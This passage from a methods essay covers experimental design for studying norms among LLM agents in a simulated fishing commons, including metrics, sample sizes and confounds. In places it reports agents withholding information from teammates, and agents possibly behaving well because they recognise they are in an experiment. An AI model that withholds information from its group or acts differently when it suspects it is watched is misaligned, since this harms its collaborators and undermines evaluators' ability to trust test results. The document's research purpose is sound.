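| Both | Amount | The "everyone" question, when the arithmetic is already done |
| Private pledge | No pledge | Committing oneself |
| Public, self-written | Private pledge | Having an audience |
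| Public, self-written | Public, assigned | Choosing one's own promise |

The third comparison is the best test of whether universal reasoning adds anything beyond a number. The fifth comparison still combines two effects, because a public pledge both binds the speaker and informs the listeners. To separate them, the researcher can let one agent in some groups hear the other four pledges without making one. If that agent catches less than agents in groups with no pledges, hearing pledges has its own effect.

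### What to measure

*Compliance* is the share of catches at or below the limit. The researcher applies the same limit to every group, including those that never heard it. *Survival* is whether the lake still holds at least 5 tons after a year. A group that never fishes also passes this test, so the researcher also reports the total catch as a share of the 600 tons the lake can yield.

Piatti and colleagues measure *equality* with a formula based on the Gini coefficient. If Rᵢ is what agent i catches in the year and n is the number of agents,

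equality = 1 − (ΣᵢΣⱼ |Rᵢ − Rⱼ|) / (2n ΣᵢRᵢ).

Suppose one agent lands 160 tons and the other four land 110 each. The differences between their catches, with every pair counted in both directions, add up to 400. Dividing this by 2 × 5 × 600 gives about 0.07, and subtracting the result from 1 gives an equality score of about 0.93. If one agent lands everything, the score is 0.2, the lowest possible for five agents.

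The *gap between pledge and act* is the catch minus the promised maximum. Averaging this gap can hide broken promises. If an agent promises to catch at most 10 tons a month, then lands 12 one month and 7 the next, its average catch is half a ton below its promise, even though it broke that promise in the first month. It is better to report how often agents exceed their promises and by how much when they do.

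This measure needs two further checks. First, experimenters should score each catch against the limit as well as the promise, because an agent that promises 20 tons and catches 20 keeps its promise but still helps to empty the lake. Second, they should compare the results with groups that make no pledges, because an agent may keep a promise by accident. If 60% of catches in groups without pledges are at or below 10 tons, and agents that promised 10 keep to it 65% of the time, the promise has raised the rate by at most 5 percentage points.

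The researcher also needs to know what the agents expect of one another, but asking them can change what they do. In *Behavior is Not Enough*, Muralidharan, Kwak and An (2026) had populations of twelve agents play a public goods game in groups of four, and asked every agent after each round which contribution was typical and which was acceptable. Depending on the model, asking raised average contributions by 0.58 to 1.39 tokens, out of the 10 each agent had. The agents saw their own answers again before the next round, so they may have treated those answers as targets.

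Because the agents are programs rather than people, the researcher can save the complete state of a run, put the questions to a copy of the group, and then delete the copy. The original group continues without having received the questions, so they can't affect its behavior.

### How many runs it takes

If all five runs of one version survive and three of five survive with the other, that is weak evidence that the versions differ. If chance alone divided the eight surviving runs and two collapses between the versions, the split would be at least this uneven 44% of the time (Fisher's exact test, p = 0.44). With five runs of each version, the survival counts have to differ by at least four, such as five against one, to reach the usual 5% significance level.

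Curvo and colleagues ran each version three times. With so few runs, even three survivals against none gives p = 0.10, so the result for any one model isn't convincing on its own. Their replication is convincing because four models showed the same change, from early collapse to surviving a full year.

To tell a survival rate of 40% from one of 70%, a researcher needs about 42 runs of each version. This gives an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the 5% level. The calculation is

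n = [1.96 √(2 × 0.55 × 0.45) + 0.84 √(0.4 × 0.6 + 0.7 × 0.3)]² / (0.7 − 0.4)² ≈ 42,

where 0.55 is the average of the two rates, 1.96 corresponds to the 5% level and 0.84 to the 80% chance. Fisher's test is more cautious and needs about 49.

The sample size is the number of runs, not the number of agents or decisions. Forty-two runs contain up to 2,520 catches, but these are not independent, because the five agents in a group read the same messages and fish the same stock. One greedy catch in March can affect every later catch in the run. If the results of m agents in a group have a correlation of ρ, they provide only 1/(1 + (m − 1)ρ) as much information as results from m independent agents. With a correlation of 0.5, 25 agents from five runs provide about as much information as eight independent agents.

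Detecting a difference takes fewer runs with a graded measure, such as compliance, than with survival. If compliance, averaged over each run, has a standard deviation of 20 percentage points between runs, about 28 runs of each version are enough to detect a difference of 15 points.

The case for using both mechanisms together depends on an interaction between them, which takes far more runs to detect than a main effect of the same size. Suppose 30% of groups survive with neither the question nor a pledge, 40% with either one alone and 80% with both. The pledge adds 10 points without the question and 40 points with it, so the interaction is 30 points. A researcher can detect a main effect of that size with 84 runs in total, by comparing one half of them with the other. The interaction is a difference between two differences, each of which uses only half of the runs. Its standard error is twice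 as large, so detecting it takes about four times as many runs, 336 in all.

Running all 16 versions 42 times each would take 672 runs. If each agent calls the model three times a month, to choose a catch, talk and take notes, that is about 121,000 calls. A researcher who can't make that many calls will learn more from running four versions 84 times each than from running all 16 a few times.

The researcher should run a short pilot first, because no number of runs will reveal an effect if every group already survives without either mechanism. Groups of strong models may well do so in the ordinary lake scenario. If they do, the researcher can make the scenario harder until about 40% of groups survive with neither information nor pledges. For example, a buyer could secretly offer one agent double the price for that month's catch.

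### Whether the group has a norm

If groups with the question and a public pledge keep the lake full, they may have formed a norm, or each agent may just be following its prompt's suggestion. By Bicchieri's definition, it is a norm only if the agents' willingness to comply depends on what they expect of one another. A language model's behaviour can show this dependence whether or not the model has preferences.

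The general instructions must not suggest the behaviour that the test is looking for. Muralidharan and colleagues found that agents moved their contributions towards what they had called acceptable, as people with a norm would. But the instructions had told the agents that they might adjust to "what seems to be expected in the group".

**Removing the prompt.** After June, the program stops showing the information and asking for pledges, but the agents keep their notes and conversations. If they still comply more than groups that never saw the information or made pledges, the group is now maintaining the rule on its own.

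The agents might also be repeating a familiar number rather than applying the rule. A sudden fish disease can test this. If it cuts the stock to 60 tons, the rule allows each agent 2 tons. Agents who repeat the old number take 10 tons each and leave 10 tons in the lake.

A newcomer who hasn't read the prompt can learn the rule only from the other members. *NormGym* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested how well models do this. It put a newcomer in a simulated café, shop or similar place where everyone followed an arbitrary rule, such as queuing in a zigzag. Nobody stated the rule, but a red X appeared over anyone who broke it. After 200 steps, the newcomer had to complete new tasks there without breaking the rule.

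The best model, Claude Opus 5, succeeded in 55.3% of attempts. GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded in 44.0%, but in 90.7% when it was told the rule, so its main difficulty was finding out the rule. The models learned most from their own penalties and hardly anything from watching others comply. In one run, GPT-5.6 Sol believed nobody was allowed to move near members of another group. It watched others make 173 such moves without penalty and gave up the belief only after a penalty of its own.

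A newcomer on the lake may therefore fail to learn the limit because the model is weak, even if the group has a norm. A newcomer can also appear to have learned a limit of 10 tons from the group when it has only worked out the number from the rules of the lake. Having the founding members settle on an arbitrary limit of 8 tons helps, because a newcomer who takes 8 has probably learned it from them.

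Li and colleagues also checked whether successful newcomers were just imitating. For eight rules that GPT-5.6 Sol had followed perfectly, they gave the other agents a habit unrelated to the rule. The model still followed six of the rules perfectly and never mistook the habit for the rule. Similarly, the founding fishers could all end their messages with a remark about the weather, which a newcomer has no need to copy.

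The number of newcomers also matters. *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues, 2025) describes a contest that tested each agent both in the majority and as a visitor among agents with another strategy. On the lake, one newcomer can join four old members in some runs, and four newcomers can join one old member in others.

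The hardest version of the test replaces one member at a time until no founders remain. Robert Jacobs and Donald Campbell did this with people in 1961. Their accomplices planted an arbitrary judgment in the group, and it persisted for several generations of members after the accomplices had left. If five agents who never saw the original prompt still keep to 8 tons, obedience to that prompt can't explain it.

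**Criticism and punishment.** A program takes over one of five fishers and catches 10 tons, although the group's limit is 8 tons each. This harms nobody, because the five catch 42 tons in total and the lake refills. If the others object, they are objecting to the broken limit, not to any damage.

In GovSim, only about 1% of messages served mainly to excuse or punish someone's behaviour, although some complaints may have been counted as negotiation. Universal punishment can be just as uninformative as very little. In *Validating Generative Agent-Based Models of Social Norm Enforcement* (Cross, Haber and Yamins, 2025), GPT-4o agents could pay $2 to take $6 from a stranger who had shared nothing with someone else. When the agents had no individual personalities, all of them paid. The researcher therefore has to compare reactions to the 10-ton catch in a group with a limit and a group without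 one.

The same five agents then move to another resource, a pasture, and keep their memories. GovSim's own pasture has the same numbers as the lake, so an agent could succeed there by repeating "10". A better test uses a pasture with 90 hectares of grass, where whatever the sheep leave triples by the next month. The group can then use 60 hectares a month, or 12 each. Groups that had the "everyone" question on the lake should find the new limit more often than groups that didn't. As in the contest that Smith and colleagues describe, whoever writes the prompts shouldn't know which resource will come next.

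One test varies whether agents expect others to defect. Before one month's catch, some agents read that three of the other four plan to take 20 tons, and the rest read that all four plan to keep to the limit. If the agents follow a social norm, they should comply less after the first message. If they comply equally after both, they are following the rule unconditionally, out of obedience or something like a private moral principle. A second pair of messages can tell agents either that the others disapprove of overfishing or that they don't.

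A purely self-interested agent may also hold back only while others do, since that keeps the lake productive. The researcher can test for this by telling one agent that it will leave the lake for good after this month. Self-interest then favours taking as much as possible, but a norm follower who expects the others to comply should still keep to the limit.

The last test and the newcomer test should count most. They come closest to Bicchieri's definition because they show whether compliance depends on other members and whether the rule exists outside the prompt. A group that passes both could still have a norm even if it doesn't apply the rule to a pasture, since many human norms apply to only one setting. If the agents keep following the rule after the prompt is removed, that is weak evidence unless they also respond correctly to the fish disease.

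### What can mislead

**Games in the training data.** A model's training data may include descriptions of GovSim, which has been public since 2024, and of the classic experiments it resembles. Behaviour that suits the published game but not the one the agent is playing is a sign of a memorised answer.

Bin Tareaf looked for this by changing the payoffs. In one version of the repeated prisoner's dilemma, cooperation was always the better choice. Qwen3-32B cooperated in each of the first nine rounds but defected in 32% of final rounds, much as players do in the ordinary game, even though it gained nothing by defecting.

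A similar check uses a lake that holds 120 tons of fish, with a stock that grows by half each month. The fishers can take 40 tons a month, or 8 each, and the stock will still recover to 120. If agents who know these rules still settle on 10 tons each, they are probably reciting a memorized answer.

**Wording.** In Bin Tareaf's study, swapping the order of the two actions in the prompt cut Qwen3-14B's cooperation by 58 percentage points. Effects this large were uncommon. Changes to the presentation alone had a significant effect in 8 of 71 comparisons, and changes to the content did in 56 of 111.

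Experimenters can check whether a result depends on wording by writing perhaps six versions of each text and spreading the runs over them. If the "everyone" question helps in only one of the six, the result applies only to that wording. More runs with the same wording can't reveal this. Several of Bin Tareaf's models behaved identically in all 30 runs of a game, so the runs after the first added little information.

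Five copies of one model may agree because each would have made the same choice alone. Bin Tareaf had 24 agents choose names from a list of ten and rewarded matching choices. In five models, the first twenty pairs all chose the first name in the list, before any convention could have spread. When each agent saw the list in a different order, agreement took between 75 and 129 interactions instead of 50.

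In the lake scenario, the warning sign is perfect agreement in the first month, before the agents have talked. The researcher can also run each agent separately with four programmed companions, then combine the agents' catches into imaginary groups. If the imaginary groups do as well as the real ones, interaction between the agents has not improved the results.

Using different models or personalities makes agents less alike, but a personality is also an instruction that can change how much they cooperate. A self-interested personality eliminated cooperation in two of the models Bin Tareaf tested. Every version of the experiment should therefore use the same mix of models and personalities.

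**Lost pledges.** Many agent programs show the model only recent events or a summary of older ones. If the agents pledge once in January, the pledge may be gone from the text the model sees by spring. Compliance then drops suddenly in the month the pledge disappears, whereas a weakening commitment would probably reduce compliance more gradually. The program should record everything each agent could read at every decision.

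GovSim instructs agents to make money, so an agent that breaks a pledge may just be following instructions. The prompt for some groups should instead state that they live off the lake and that nobody has set them a target. If agents keep their pledges only in these groups, the instruction to make money was overriding pledges in the others.

Telling agents to cooperate doesn't guarantee that they will, either. Yadav, Black and Sourbut (2026), in *More Capable, Less Cooperative?*, told ten agents to maximize the group's revenue in a setup where they lost nothing by sharing information. Groups running on OpenAI's o3 completed only 17% of the tasks they could have. When a program answered all requests for information, the figure rose to 95%, so the agents knew how to do the work. When a program made the requests and left the agents to answer them, the figure was 15%, because the agents withheld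 information.

The lake scenario can similarly separate inability from other causes of overfishing. An agent that can't name the sustainable catch when asked lacks the ability to work it out, but one that names it correctly and still takes 20 tons beside four programmed fishers who take 10 is overfishing for some other reason.

An agent may behave well because it recognizes that it is in an experiment. Its messages sometimes reveal this, for instance by mentioning the tragedy of the commons. The researcher can also ask another copy of the model, in a separate session, what the instructions remind it of. The answer is only a rough guide, since Bin Tareaf found that recognizing a game did not predict how a model played it.

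A more informative test keeps the numbers and changes the story. Five software agents could share a monthly allowance of computing time, with whatever they leave unused doubling up to a maximum. If agents keep their pledges in the lake story but not in this more ordinary one, the lake results probably won't predict what agents do at work.

### What agents can tell us about people

Bin Tareaf tested whether agents can substitute for human groups by comparing the twelve models with published human results. In a public goods game, people typically contribute about half of their money in the first round and about 15% by the tenth. A model counted as equivalent if the 90% confidence interval for its difference from the human figure lay entirely between −10 and +10 percentage points. This is stricter than finding no significant difference, which can happen just because there are too few runs.

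Eight of the eleven models with enough data matched people in the first round, but none did in the last. Seven contributed more in the last round than in the first, and only one contributed less. A simple program with no language model, which contributes when others do, came much closer to the human pattern, with its contributions falling from 48% to 7%.

The option to punish, which raises contributions in human groups, lowered final contributions in four of the nine models that Bin Tareaf could compare, by as much as 53% of an agent's money. Contributions tended to fall most in the models that spent the most on punishment.

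This is discouraging for research on norms, because norms depend on how people respond to one another over time, and the agents matched people only before they had anything to respond to. All twelve models were small enough to run on one consumer graphics card, so the largest current models may do better. The human results came mostly from university participants in Europe, North America and Israel, so a model that differs from them may still resemble people elsewhere.

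Adjusting the agents can make them behave more like people. Cross and colleagues added personalities and a step in which each agent considered what its partner was like. Their agents then sent 22% more money to players who had punished selfishness, an effect already known in people. But if a researcher keeps adding parts until the agents reproduce a known result, that result can no longer be used to test whether the agents behave like people.

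The adjusted agents also contributed more when they could talk before each round. Decades of experiments have found the same in people, but the model's training data probably included reports of them, so this result isn't independent confirmation. Any new predictions would still have to be tested with new data from people.

Agents are more useful for preparing a human experiment. Trial runs with agents can reveal an ambiguous pledge or a loophole in the rules within an afternoon, and help identify which of the 16 versions are worth trying on people. With human fishers, comparing only two versions at 42 groups each would take 420 participants.
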